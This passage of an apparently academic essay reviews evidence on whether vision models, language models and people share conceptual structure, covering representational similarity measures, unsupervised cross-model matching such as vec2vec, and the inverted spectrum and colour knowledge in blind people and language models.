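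They then used another model to help write long captions for images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Using RSA, they found that agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to a length somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Missing detail in the captions therefore can't fully explain the gap, and the models seem to organise similar information in different ways.

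However, some of the ImageNet results show that vision and language models also share structure finer than broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues compared distances only among photographs of the same category, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent as high as agreement between vision models. This finer structure is not enough for the models to pick out the same few neighbours from millions, so the nearest-neighbour results show agreement only on broad categories.

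The tendency for more capable language models to agree more with vision models also looks weaker among newer ones. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement levelled off among recent models rather than following the trend Huh and colleagues had reported. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting ordinary text.

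### Stronger and weaker tests

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from using tests of different strengths. Two systems that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and systems that agree on the order must agree on every item's nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. Systems A and E, for example, share all their neighbours at *k* = 2 but order the distances differently. The Platonic hypothesis, in its idealised form, concerns the strongest kind of agreement, but the main evidence for it came from testing one of the weakest.

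Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in large collections at least partly to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it when there are more items. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the two papers differ mostly in emphasis. Shi and colleagues' measurements also support the idea that vision and language models don't share fine detail. The typical score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as they enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384, while the score for language models that differed only in their random starting values hardly changed.

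Shi and colleagues disagree more seriously with Gröger and colleagues. When researchers shuffle the captions and keep the highest score each time, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers where the real match is best. Those chance scores can also grow quickly from one model to the next, so the correction can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and CKA into one of −0.85, while in the Pythia family it left the trend almost unchanged. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

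That seems right, but their results also show how fragile the trends are. Two of the four families had only three model sizes each. Huh and colleagues had also cut off extreme values in the embeddings before measuring similarity. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the trends with model size reversed for both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score.

A higher score would still not show what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that such measures can't solve the disjunction problem. For example, they can't determine whether a state stands for dogs alone or also for wolves at dusk.

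### Comparing models with people

To compare models with people, researchers often use an odd-one-out task, in which they present three things and ask which is least like the other two. Whether two items are grouped together depends on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. If people group two objects together in many different trios, a computer can place those objects close together in a space and use their positions to predict new choices.

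Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from language models, including some that can process images. These covered less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible trios, so the researchers had to infer most of the structure. They fitted a space with 66 interpretable dimensions, in which objects formed clusters much like those in people's judgements. The objects' positions also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that the models that could process images made choices more like people's. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share "fundamental similarities" with human ones but aren't identical.

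Their space summarises the models' answers, so it doesn't directly record the distances inside any layer. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) instead uses models' internal embeddings of the photographs to predict which object the models would leave out, and compares the predictions with the choices of 12,340 people.

A structure inferred from answers may also depend on the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) examined 30 items with more than one task, including one where participants chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The structure of people's concepts was consistent across tasks, but that of the models' concepts varied with the task. These were early models, so newer ones may be more consistent.

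Overall agreement can also hide differences on particular dimensions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close to people's for features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less close for sensory and movement features. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and its gains were associated with its training on images.

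Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, tested whether models capture the meanings that people share when one of them tells the other a story. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The experiment went as follows:

1. One person told eight stories in Mandarin while the researchers recorded her or his brain activity.
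2. Twenty-two listeners heard the recordings while the researchers recorded theirs.
3. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, such as space, emotion and causality.
4. The researchers tested whether these ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's, beyond what the sounds of the words could explain.

Both the human and the model ratings helped, and the resulting patterns also predicted how well individual listeners understood the stories. The two sets of ratings did about equally well overall, but their geometry differed. The largest gaps were in how alive something is, how emotional it is and how much it has to do with other people. Larger models came closer to people. The most recent of the five models was GPT-4.1, so the gaps may be smaller in current models.

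These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found the largest gaps in the senses and movement. However, only Hong and colleagues related the ratings to brain activity, so the two studies measured different things. Hong and colleagues also used only one speaker, and their raters saw each word without its context. It is therefore too early to say which parts of meaning are hardest for models. There is better evidence that two sets of ratings can predict the same brain responses about equally well and still have different structures.

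### Like behaviour with unlike structure

The same is true inside a network. Suppose network 1 places dog, wolf, cat and truck at their positions in system A, and its last layer calculates an answer from each position. Network 2 triples every horizontal coordinate, but its last layer divides that coordinate by three before doing the same calculation. The stretching makes cat, instead of wolf, dog's nearest neighbour in network 2. The two networks still give the same answer to every possible input, so no test of their answers could reveal this difference.

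Shi and colleagues studied this freedom in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting values. With the plainest training method, none of the 48 pairs passed any of their tests of agreement, which used neighbours, distances and CKA, and more data made no difference. When they added weight decay, a common penalty on large connection strengths, the networks agreed reliably once they had enough data. The structure these networks learned therefore depended on a detail of the training as well as on the task.

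This freedom may lead to less variation in more realistic networks. Shi and colleagues trained networks on 250,000 images without weight decay and expected neighbours in a small internal layer to be unreliable from one run to the next. Instead, all 96 pairs passed the nearest-neighbour test.

Researchers sometimes use model stitching to test whether two networks have compatible representations. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trainable layer and see whether the combination still performs well. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that this test can overstate compatibility if researchers judge only the final output, because the connecting layer can exploit quirks in how the networks make decisions. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues,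 as evidence that networks can function similarly even when their internal representations don't match.

Cases like these are a problem for the view that shared meaning requires shared structure. If distances between positions fix content, then "dog" has a different content in networks 1 and 2, even though on no input would one be right and the other wrong. Shea's theory avoids this problem because it allows two networks to represent the same things with different arrangements.

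A structuralist could reply that meaning depends on how the rest of the system uses the positions. The last layer of network 2 undoes the stretching, so the two networks have the same structure in terms of use. This reply is sensible, but it implies that the distances researchers measure with RSA or the nearest-neighbour score may not be the ones that matter for meaning.

Alternatively, the structuralist could count two structures as the same if we can turn one into the other by stretching, slanting or rotating it. This makes structures match too easily. Dog, wolf and cat form a triangle, and we can turn any triangle into any other in this way, so all six ways of pairing the three animals in one network with the three in the other would count as perfect matches. On a flat sheet, a fourth point such as truck can rule some of these pairings out. But a space with 4,000 axes has room for 4,001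 points that we could match perfectly with another 4,001 in any order.

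## Can concepts be matched across systems from structure alone?

Laakso and Cottrell knew which activity patterns to pair in their colour networks, because the same colour sample had produced both. Huh and colleagues knew which caption belonged to which photograph. In unpaired matching, the program receives only two tables of distances, with no labels in common, and has to work out which items correspond. If it can, the two structures agree in a way that singles out one pairing.

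### Three piles of photographs

Suppose we have three unlabelled piles of photographs, each showing one kind of thing. In a vision model, piles 1 and 2 are 7 apart, piles 1 and 3 are 8 apart, and piles 2 and 3 are 3 apart. In a language model, "cat" is 2 from "dog" and 9 from "truck", and "dog" is 7 from "truck". To score a way of matching words to piles, we subtract the distance between each pair of words from the distance between their piles, square the results and add them up, so a lower total means a better fit.

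| Pile 1 | Pile 2 | Pile 3 | Squared differences (piles 1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | dog | cat | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| truck | cat | dog | 4 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| cat | dog | truck | 25 + 1 + 16 | 42 |
| cat | truck | dog | 4 + 36 + 16 | 56 |
| dog | cat | truck | 25 + 1 + 36 | 62 |
| dog | truck | cat | 0 + 36 + 36 | 72 |

Pile 1 clearly goes with "truck". The choice between "cat" and "dog" is much less certain, because swapping the distances of 7 and 8 would also swap the two totals at the top of the table.

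With *n* items in each system, there are *n*! possible pairings, or *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Ten items allow 3,628,800, which a computer checking a million a second would get through in under four seconds. Twenty items allow about 2.4 billion billion, which would take the same computer about 77,000 years. Each pair can't be judged separately, because how well it fits depends on how the other items are paired. This is called a quadratic assignment problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried a leading commercial program on such problems, and it produced no solution within an hour and a half when there were more than 40 items.

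Matching can therefore fail either because the program doesn't find the best-fitting pairing or because the best-fitting pairing is wrong.

### Does the right pairing fit best?

In 2002 the psychologists Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky described a program called ABSURDIST, which matched concepts across two systems using only the similarities between concepts within each system. Their simulations also showed that these similarities were far more useful when combined with some information from outside the two systems.

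Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested the idea on real data. They built one system of concepts from text, one from photographs and one from sound recordings. They counted how often words occurred near each other in the text, and how often things occurred together in the photographs and recordings, according to labels that people or software had attached. An algorithm turned these counts into embeddings.

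Roads and Love already knew the correct pairing, so instead of searching for the best one, they drew up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones fitted better. For text and photographs, the correlation between accuracy and fit was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but it rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding concepts enormously increases the number of wrong pairings, but it also makes each concept easier to recognise, because a concept has 299 distances to distinguish it in a set of 300 and only 9 in a set of 10.

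Some wrong pairings fit better than the right one. Roads and Love call these misleading mappings and scored how common they were on a scale from 0 (every wrong pairing is misleading) to 1 (none is). With ten random concepts, text and photographs scored 0.50, so the right pairing hardly stood out. Adding the sound recordings raised the score to 0.61. With 59 concepts, the score was about 0.95 with or without sound.

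Small sets of words that children learn early did better than small sets of random words, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.53 at the smallest size. Perhaps children learn some words early because those words are easy to match with what they see. Roads and Love also suggest that parents may choose such words, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

Swapping similar concepts barely changes the fit. Swapping two from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered it by 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for two from different groups, such as pear and violin. A little noise could easily hide a swap within a group.

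One reason to discount these results somewhat is that the system built from photographs was not wholly independent of language. The people who labelled the photographs had already divided their contents into categories that English words name. Roads and Love repeated the test with embeddings that a neural network had computed from the pixels, and the score was still relatively high. But they used one photograph from each named category, so people had still decided what the categories were.

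A few known pairs make the task much easier. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of early word learning by Aho and colleagues, in which the learner starts with some words already linked to images. It then sees two new words and two new images, and chooses the pairing in which the words' similarities to the known words best match the images' similarities to the known images. Guessing would be right half the time. The learner was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83. It did better when it had acquired the known concepts in roughly the order that children do. This suggests that structure helps a learner extend a vocabulary, but the learner needed another way to link its first words to images.

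### Translating without a dictionary

Researchers have tested unpaired matching longest in translation. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used a small bilingual dictionary to fit a linear map from the word vectors of one language to those of another. Four years later, Alexis Conneau and colleagues found a map without a dictionary. They trained one network to map the first language's vectors into the second language's space, and another to distinguish the mapped vectors from the second language's own. When the second network could no longer reliably tell them apart, the two sets of vectors had nearly the same shape, and the map usually placed a word close to its translation.

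Many later methods used more than distances. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, notes that they often relied on word frequency or on words that two languages share. A structuralist could count word frequency as part of the structure, since it can be measured within one body of text, but shared words amount to a list of known pairs.

In 2018 Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that the method of Conneau and colleagues did much worse with languages that have many word endings, such as Finnish, and worse when the two collections of text were of different kinds. So two vocabularies may differ too much in structure to be matched, even when their speakers live in the same world and talk about much the same things. Treating identically spelled words as known pairs made the method more reliable.

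Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched whole passages of text instead of words. They took two sets of a million short passages from the same collection, with no passage in both, and embedded each set with a different model. Then they trained a network, vec2vec, to translate embeddings from one model's space into the other's. Training rewarded it for meeting three main requirements:

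- A second network could not distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back returned roughly the original.
- The similarities among a set of passages stayed the same after translation.

To test the result, they gave both models new passages. A translation counted as right if the nearest of 8,192 embeddings in the second space was the one for the same passage. Three of the five main models shared an architecture, and their embeddings were so alike that the right passage was nearly always nearest even without translation. The other pairs of models are the real test, because without translation they did no better than chance, about 0.01 per cent. The table gives the range of results for these pairs and for pairs that include CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

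| What vec2vec translated | Right passage nearest |
|---|---|
| Passages like those it had trained on | 82–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Passages from text-only models to CLIP | 0–35% |
| Passages from CLIP to text-only models | 0–72% |

The first row is an impressive result for a method with no known pairs. The other rows show that its success depends on having similar material and similar models. With medical records, the translation often landed close to the right record but missed it. For one pair of models, vec2vec was right only 8 per cent of the time, but it ranked the right record 346th out of 8,192 on average, compared with around 4,096th for guessing. The method also needed a lot of text. One translation was right 81 per cent of the time when Jha and colleagues trained it with 50,000 passages from the first model, but only 1 per cent of the time with 10,000. Training was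 also unreliable, and for one pair of unrelated models only 3 of 15 attempts reached 80 per cent.

Dar found a simpler method, which starts with something very like the three piles of photographs:

1. Sort the passages in each space into 20 clusters, and find the centre of each.
2. Match the two sets of centres, using only the similarities among them.
3. Describe every passage by its similarities to the matched centres, and pair it with the average of the passages in the other space that have the most similar descriptions.
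4. Find the rotation that brings these rough pairs closest together, then use it to find better pairs, and repeat.

The first two steps can go wrong, so Dar runs them 30 times and combines the results. The method was right 96 to 100 per cent of the time on the same pairs of models. It needed only 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

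Dar's map is close to a rotation, so its success is good evidence that the two spaces have much the same shape. But the shapes are not identical. After Dar subtracted the average embedding in each space, the cosine between a translated embedding and the real one was typically between 0.5 and 0.7. The right passage was still the nearest, so agreement can be well short of perfect and still single out one pairing.

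### Matching photographs with words

All of these text models learned from language. Schnaus and colleagues tried to match language models with vision models, which is closer to asking how words relate to things. They took ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each one, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many photographs and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases that name the category. Then they looked for the pairing of image and text averages that best preserved the distances between categories.

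A random pairing gets one category in ten right on average. Most of the 32 vision models did better. The best on average was DINOv2, which had learned from photographs without any text. It got 80 per cent of the categories right with one combination of language model and photograph collection, and all of them with another. These categories were easier to match than the ten random concepts in Roads and Love's study, perhaps because six are animals and four are vehicles, and because averaging many photographs removes much of the noise.

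Finding the best possible pairing was important. In one test, that pairing got every category right, while a faster program that often stopped at a pairing it couldn't improve by small changes was right only 38 per cent of the time.

In these tests, the photographs were already in the right groups. Schnaus and colleagues also had a computer group unlabelled photographs by their embeddings, then matched the centres of the groups with the ten words and gave each photograph its group's word. At best, 51 per cent of the photographs got the right label, compared with 10 per cent by chance. This is a striking result for a program given no labelled photographs, though well below what a program trained on them can achieve.

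For larger problems, they drew on two collections with 100 categories each. They used the known pairing to find sets of categories whose distances agreed especially well in a vision model and a language model, then tested whether their program could recover that pairing without help. It often succeeded with fewer than 40 categories, but accuracy dropped as the sets grew. Blind matching is therefore possible for some sizeable sets, but we can't infer from this how well the method would do with 40 categories that weren't selected for their close agreement.

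Schnaus and colleagues name some obstacles that better software would not remove. A concept such as freedom of speech has no typical appearance, so a vision model may have nothing to match with it. Symmetry is another problem, since several pairings may fit equally well, as with evenly spaced hues. Large collections are even harder to match. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models share few close neighbours among millions of items. They say the results on blind matching come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic data.

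They also question the assumption that every item has exactly one partner, since a photograph can have many good captions and a caption can suit many photographs. When they allowed for several correct partners, agreement about nearest neighbours fell.

### What the researchers already knew

The programs were given no known pairs, but the researchers already knew that the systems had the same subject matter, so the programs did not have to test whether a correct pairing existed. Roads and Love kept only the concepts that appeared in all the systems. Schnaus and colleagues used the same ten categories for both systems, and Jha and colleagues drew both sets of passages from one collection.

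This matters because a matching program will return a best pairing for any two tables of the same size. Given system A and the musical instruments with the same distances, it would pair dog with violin and report a perfect fit. Even when two structures are too large to match by coincidence, they may match for an unexpected reason. Schnaus and colleagues found that even the raw pixels of photographs fitted their own captions better than shuffled captions. They think this is because similar things tend to appear in similar scenes, such as animals in green landscapes. A program could therefore match "deer" with the right photographs partly because of the grass in them.

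### What Quine's linguist could learn

Quine worried that conflicting ways of translating a language might all fit everything a linguist could observe about how people speak it. Roads and Love offer matching as an answer to one form of this worry. In their version of the gavagai example, a speaker points at a rabbit, and the word might refer to the animal, its ears, the colour of its fur or the grass it is eating. The linguist can look beyond this one occasion and compare how "gavagai" relates to the speaker's other words with how rabbits, ears, colours and grass relate to other things. If the structure is irregular enough, only one way of translating the whole vocabulary will fit well.

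That answers part of the problem. In practice, a large vocabulary need not have many equally good translations, and the results for 300 concepts suggest that wrong translations usually fit worse.

Matching concepts by structure can't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages or attached rabbit parts, because a vision model has only one position for all three. It also doesn't answer the permutation argument, which applies to both systems at once.

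### Who marks the answers?

To say that a program got 80 per cent of its pairs right, researchers need an answer key. For the photographs, the key is a set of labels from people who looked at them and already knew what "cat" and "dog" refer to. For translation between languages, it is a dictionary, whose compilers knew how people use the words of both languages. For vec2vec, it is a record of which passage produced each embedding. This record shows only that two embeddings came from the same passage, and it would work equally well if the passage were nonsense.

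None of these keys comes from the distances, and when a key and the best fit disagree, researchers trust the key. Suppose pile 2 turns out to contain photographs of cats, but the best pairing gave it the word "dog". We would say that the program had made a mistake, not that "dog" might refer to cats. If the best fit determined which items had the same content, there could be no such mistakes, and Roads and Love could not have found any misleading mappings.

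A structuralist can reasonably reply that three distances are a tiny part of anyone's conceptual structure, and that she never claimed so small a part fixes content. A fuller comparison would include how cats and dogs relate to mice, leads, kennels and hundreds of other things, and would probably correct the mistake. Roads and Love's results support her, since misleading mappings became much rarer as they added concepts. On this view, the labels are a quick way to learn what we could also work out from the complete structures.

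She can add that answer keys are sometimes wrong, and that structure can correct them. A method that treats identically spelled words as known pairs would start by matching the German "Gift", which means poison, with the English "gift", but the German word's place among other German words would count in favour of "poison". For some words, a dictionary seems to have little else to rely on. There are no dragons to check the Portuguese translation of "dragon" against, so the compilers must have compared how people use the two words.

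The last point is strong for words like "dragon" and "and". But German speakers' use of "Gift" includes putting the word on bottles of dangerous substances and keeping those bottles away from children. If these dealings with poison count as part of the structure, the structuralist has extended it into the world, as Harman did. If they don't, she has to claim that relations among German words would make the translation correct even without such dealings.

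Perfect agreement between structure and labels would not show that structure fixes content. A fingerprint can identify one person among millions without error, but it does not make her who she is. An externalist, too, would expect large structures to match correctly if people acquire their concepts by dealing with the same world.

The two views lead to different conclusions only when the complete structures match but the things they are about differ, as with Oscar and his double on Twin Earth. If a program paired their concepts of water, a chemist who checked the pairing against the liquid in each planet's rivers would count it as wrong. A structuralist would have to say that the chemist was using the wrong standard.

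## Do people and models that have never seen red mean the same by "red"?

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke imagined two men with swapped colour experiences. A violet gives one man the experience that a marigold gives the other, and vice versa. Both have learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and they can sort flowers equally well, so Locke thought nobody could discover the difference. If he was right, two people could agree about every similarity among colours and still differ in what it is like to see them. Philosophers call this possibility the inverted spectrum, and the felt qualities of experience "qualia".

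Colour is a useful test case because researchers have carefully measured its similarity structure, and because some people who talk about red have never seen it. When a woman blind from birth and a sighted man both say that strawberries are red, we can ask whether they refer to the same colour, know the same things about how colours relate, and have the same experience. These questions may have different answers.

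### The shape of colour space

A circle of six evenly spaced hues has 12 symmetries. 11 of them move hues, and an inversion that followed any of those 11 would go undetected. Real hues are less uniform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains that red, green, blue and yellow each have a shade that doesn't look like a mixture of other hues, whereas every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. If a woman's color experiences were rotated an eighth of a turn from everyone else's, a pure red would look orange to her, and she would describe it as a mixture. A half turn is harder to detect because it swaps red with green and blue with yellow, so each pure hue is replaced by another pure hue.

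But colours also differ in lightness and saturation, or vividness, and these differences would make even a half turn detectable. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, but after a half turn the woman would say the opposite, and other people would notice. People can also distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so a half turn would have to give some different bluish reds the same yellowish-green appearance. She would then confuse samples that other people can tell apart.

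The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three inversions that avoid the problem with vivid yellows. One swaps red with green. Another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, so that light yellows trade places with dark blues. The third makes all these swaps. But other asymmetries count against them. A dark yellow is brown, which looks quite different from yellow, but a dark blue still looks blue. A pale bluish red is pink, while a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. The unequal number of shades also counts against swapping red with green.

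These asymmetries make it doubtful that anyone with otherwise normal human vision could have an undetectable inversion. Some philosophers think the inversion need not be possible in humans. Sydney Shoemaker proposed a creature that sees only in black, white and grey, and could have those shades reversed. Ned Block argued that the possibility of creatures with a suitably symmetrical colour space would be enough. Hilbert and Kalderon reply that any space of experienced qualities must be asymmetrical, in which case neither suggestion works. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) objects that the asymmetries Palmer relied on are accidents of how human vision developed and leave many other transformations possible.

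*The scrambling theorem* (2006) goes further and offers a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colour experiences is logically possible, whether or not colour space has symmetries. The argument about vivid yellows doesn't contradict this, because it assumes the woman would judge her inverted experiences as we would. If vivid blue things gave her the experience we have of vivid yellow, but she found that experience dark and said so, nobody could detect the inversion. Putnam's shuffle worked in much the same way, since he kept "Rex chases Tom" true by changing what "chases" stood for. The dispute is about whether someone could have our experience of vivid yellow and find it dark. A structuralist about experience would say no, because an experience she found dark would not be the one we have of vivid yellow.

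### Ninety-three colours without labels

*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) tested whether people's judgements of similarity are irregular enough to determine which of one group's colours matches which of another's. The researchers asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how different pairs of colours looked. The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers combined many people's ratings to estimate one similarity structure for each group.

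The researchers drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and gave a program only the distances between colours within each group. The program looked for the way to match the two groups' colours that best preserved those distances, and it could match a colour partly with one shade and partly with another. The researchers used the colours' labels only to check the result. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

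| Where the correct colour came among the program's matches | Average result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | 51% | 1.1% |
| Among the best three | 83% | 3.2% |
| Among the best five | 94% | 5.4% |

The program nearly always ranked the correct colour among its best few matches. If colour space had a good symmetry, it should sometimes have matched reds with greens throughout. The same method failed to align colour-blind people with people who have typical vision, so it can detect a difference in structure where we have independent reasons to expect one.

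The averages could still hide unusual individuals. If one person in fifty had an inverted spectrum, both random groups would probably contain a few such people, and the groups would still match. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge in a University of Tokyo press release that their results show nothing about individual differences. They conjecture that two people must have matching structures to have the same experiences, but they don't consider a match sufficient. They also caution that similarity ratings may partly reflect what people know about colours.

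One person can have two different colour structures. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* describes an experiment in which people ranked the similarities among nine colours. When colour-blind participants saw only the names, their rankings produced the usual colour circle. When they saw the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line between red and green. They had evidently learned from other people that red and green are very different, though the two didn't look very different to them.

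### What blind people know

People blind from birth can learn about colour only from others. In an early study by Shepard and Cooper, six blind adults divided colour names into warm and cool ones, but their judgements showed almost no trace of the colour circle. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (Marmor, 1978) repeated the test with 48 students. Sixteen had been totally blind from birth or early infancy, 16 had lost their sight later, at about 15 on average, and 16 could see. Each student ranked the 36 pairs of nine colour names from most to least similar. A computer then arranged the names on a flat map so that the distances between them matched the rankings as closely as possible.

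All three groups produced a circle that ran roughly from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The early-blind group's only reversals were gold with yellow and purple with violet, but students in this group agreed less with one another.

| Group | Variation in rankings that the group's circle explained | Students for whom it explained more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 16 of 16 |
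| Blind from about 15 | 72% | 15 of 16 |
| Blind from birth or infancy | 44% | 7 of 16 |

Memorising the order of the rainbow probably doesn't explain the blind students' colour circle. Five of them said they had thought of the rainbow or something similar, but the ten who said they hadn't produced just as good a circle. They said they had learned about colour from conversations about colourful things such as rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress to please sighted people. In the later study that included colour-blind people, however, every totally blind participant's rankings fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. Together, these results suggest that blind people can learn the main relations among colours from language, but that many learn them less precisely than sighted people do.

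Colour knowledge includes more than similarities, and *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of it. According to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), the study compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people and found that the blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone. Even associations that seem to come from the senses can exist without sight. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

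Blind people may still use this knowledge differently. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in brain imaging, people blind from birth used the same brain areas when they thought about red as when they thought about justice. He said the findings were far from definitive.

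### Colour words in language models

A language model trained only on text is in some ways like a person who has learned about colour only from conversation. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for the structure of colour in three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names. They placed each name in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances are meant to reflect how different colours look, by averaging the positions of the samples people had given that name. They then compared the similarities among these positions with those among the models' embeddings of the names.

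The agreement between the models and CIELAB was real but modest. For colour names in matched sentences such as "the skirt is red", the rank correlation in BERT's best layer was 0.24. This means that BERT and CIELAB rank two similarities in the same order roughly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector, scored 0.23. The models grouped violet with purple and lavender, but the order of colours within such groups didn't consistently match CIELAB. Warm colours tended to match better than cool ones.

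Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the embeddings to CIELAB, which scored much higher, at up to 0.76 for BERT in matched sentences. The score is the share of variation the map explains, minus the share it explains when the colours are shuffled. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made each sample's embedding by averaging the embeddings of the names people had given it, so part of the information came from people who had looked at the samples. A map could also learn where each of the 18 names belongs even if their embeddings were arranged at random. When BERT read the names without any sentence, its average rank correlation across layers was only 0.01, yet the map still scored 0.73.

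Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) tested two newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the same 93 colours. They gave the models each colour as a hex code, which specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce, and asked them to rate how different each pair was. They also calculated the distance between colours in two ways, from the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB) and from a standard formula for perceived difference based on CIELAB. The table compares each result with the average ratings of all 426 people with typical vision.

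| Compared with typical vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that colours will be matched correctly. The CIELAB formula correlated with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 did, but the program matched only four of the 93 colours correctly when it used the formula. The table also suggests that GPT-4 didn't just apply one of these two formulas to the hex codes.

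GPT-4's 91.4 per cent match with people is well above the 51 per cent match between two groups of people, but the human groups were smaller, so their averages probably contained more noise. The difference therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 agrees with people better than people agree with one another. GPT-4 is also a doubtful example of a system that has never seen red, because its training may have included images. GPT-3.5 is a better example, and it did much worse. The test also used hex codes, which describe colours numerically, so it shows more about how the models judge those numbers than about how they use the word "red".

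A model trained on images may still choose different colours from people. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared people with models that process both images and text, using a task based on a board game in which players pick a square on a grid of colours to match a word. The models chose much the same squares as people for "banana" and "pumpkin". But they chose pink for "ruby", and blue for "apple", though people agreed strongly on red. The models chose the same blue square for toads and axolotls, as if it were a default answer, so it probably doesn't reveal a belief about apples. Apart from such errors, the models matched people on broad colour categories but missed the particular shades that people agreed on.

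### Reference, knowledge and experience

A blind woman's word "red" refers to the same colour as everyone else's. If she says her coat is red and a sighted friend tells her it is green, she accepts that she was wrong about the coat, just as Burge's patient accepted that he was wrong about arthritis. Marmor thought blind people's colour words were deficient in one respect, because even if they suddenly gained sight, they couldn't point to the things the words apply to. But Putnam could refer to elms even though he couldn't pick one out either.

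The colour circle does not explain why "red" refers to red when someone who has never seen it uses the word. The group's circle explained only 8 per cent of the variation in the rankings given by one of Marmor's early-blind students. Presumably that student still used "red" to refer to red, but had unusual beliefs about it. If language models can inherit reference from the people whose text they learn from, GPT-3.5 could likewise refer to red despite its poor match. If they can't, GPT-4's good match is not enough to show that it refers to red.

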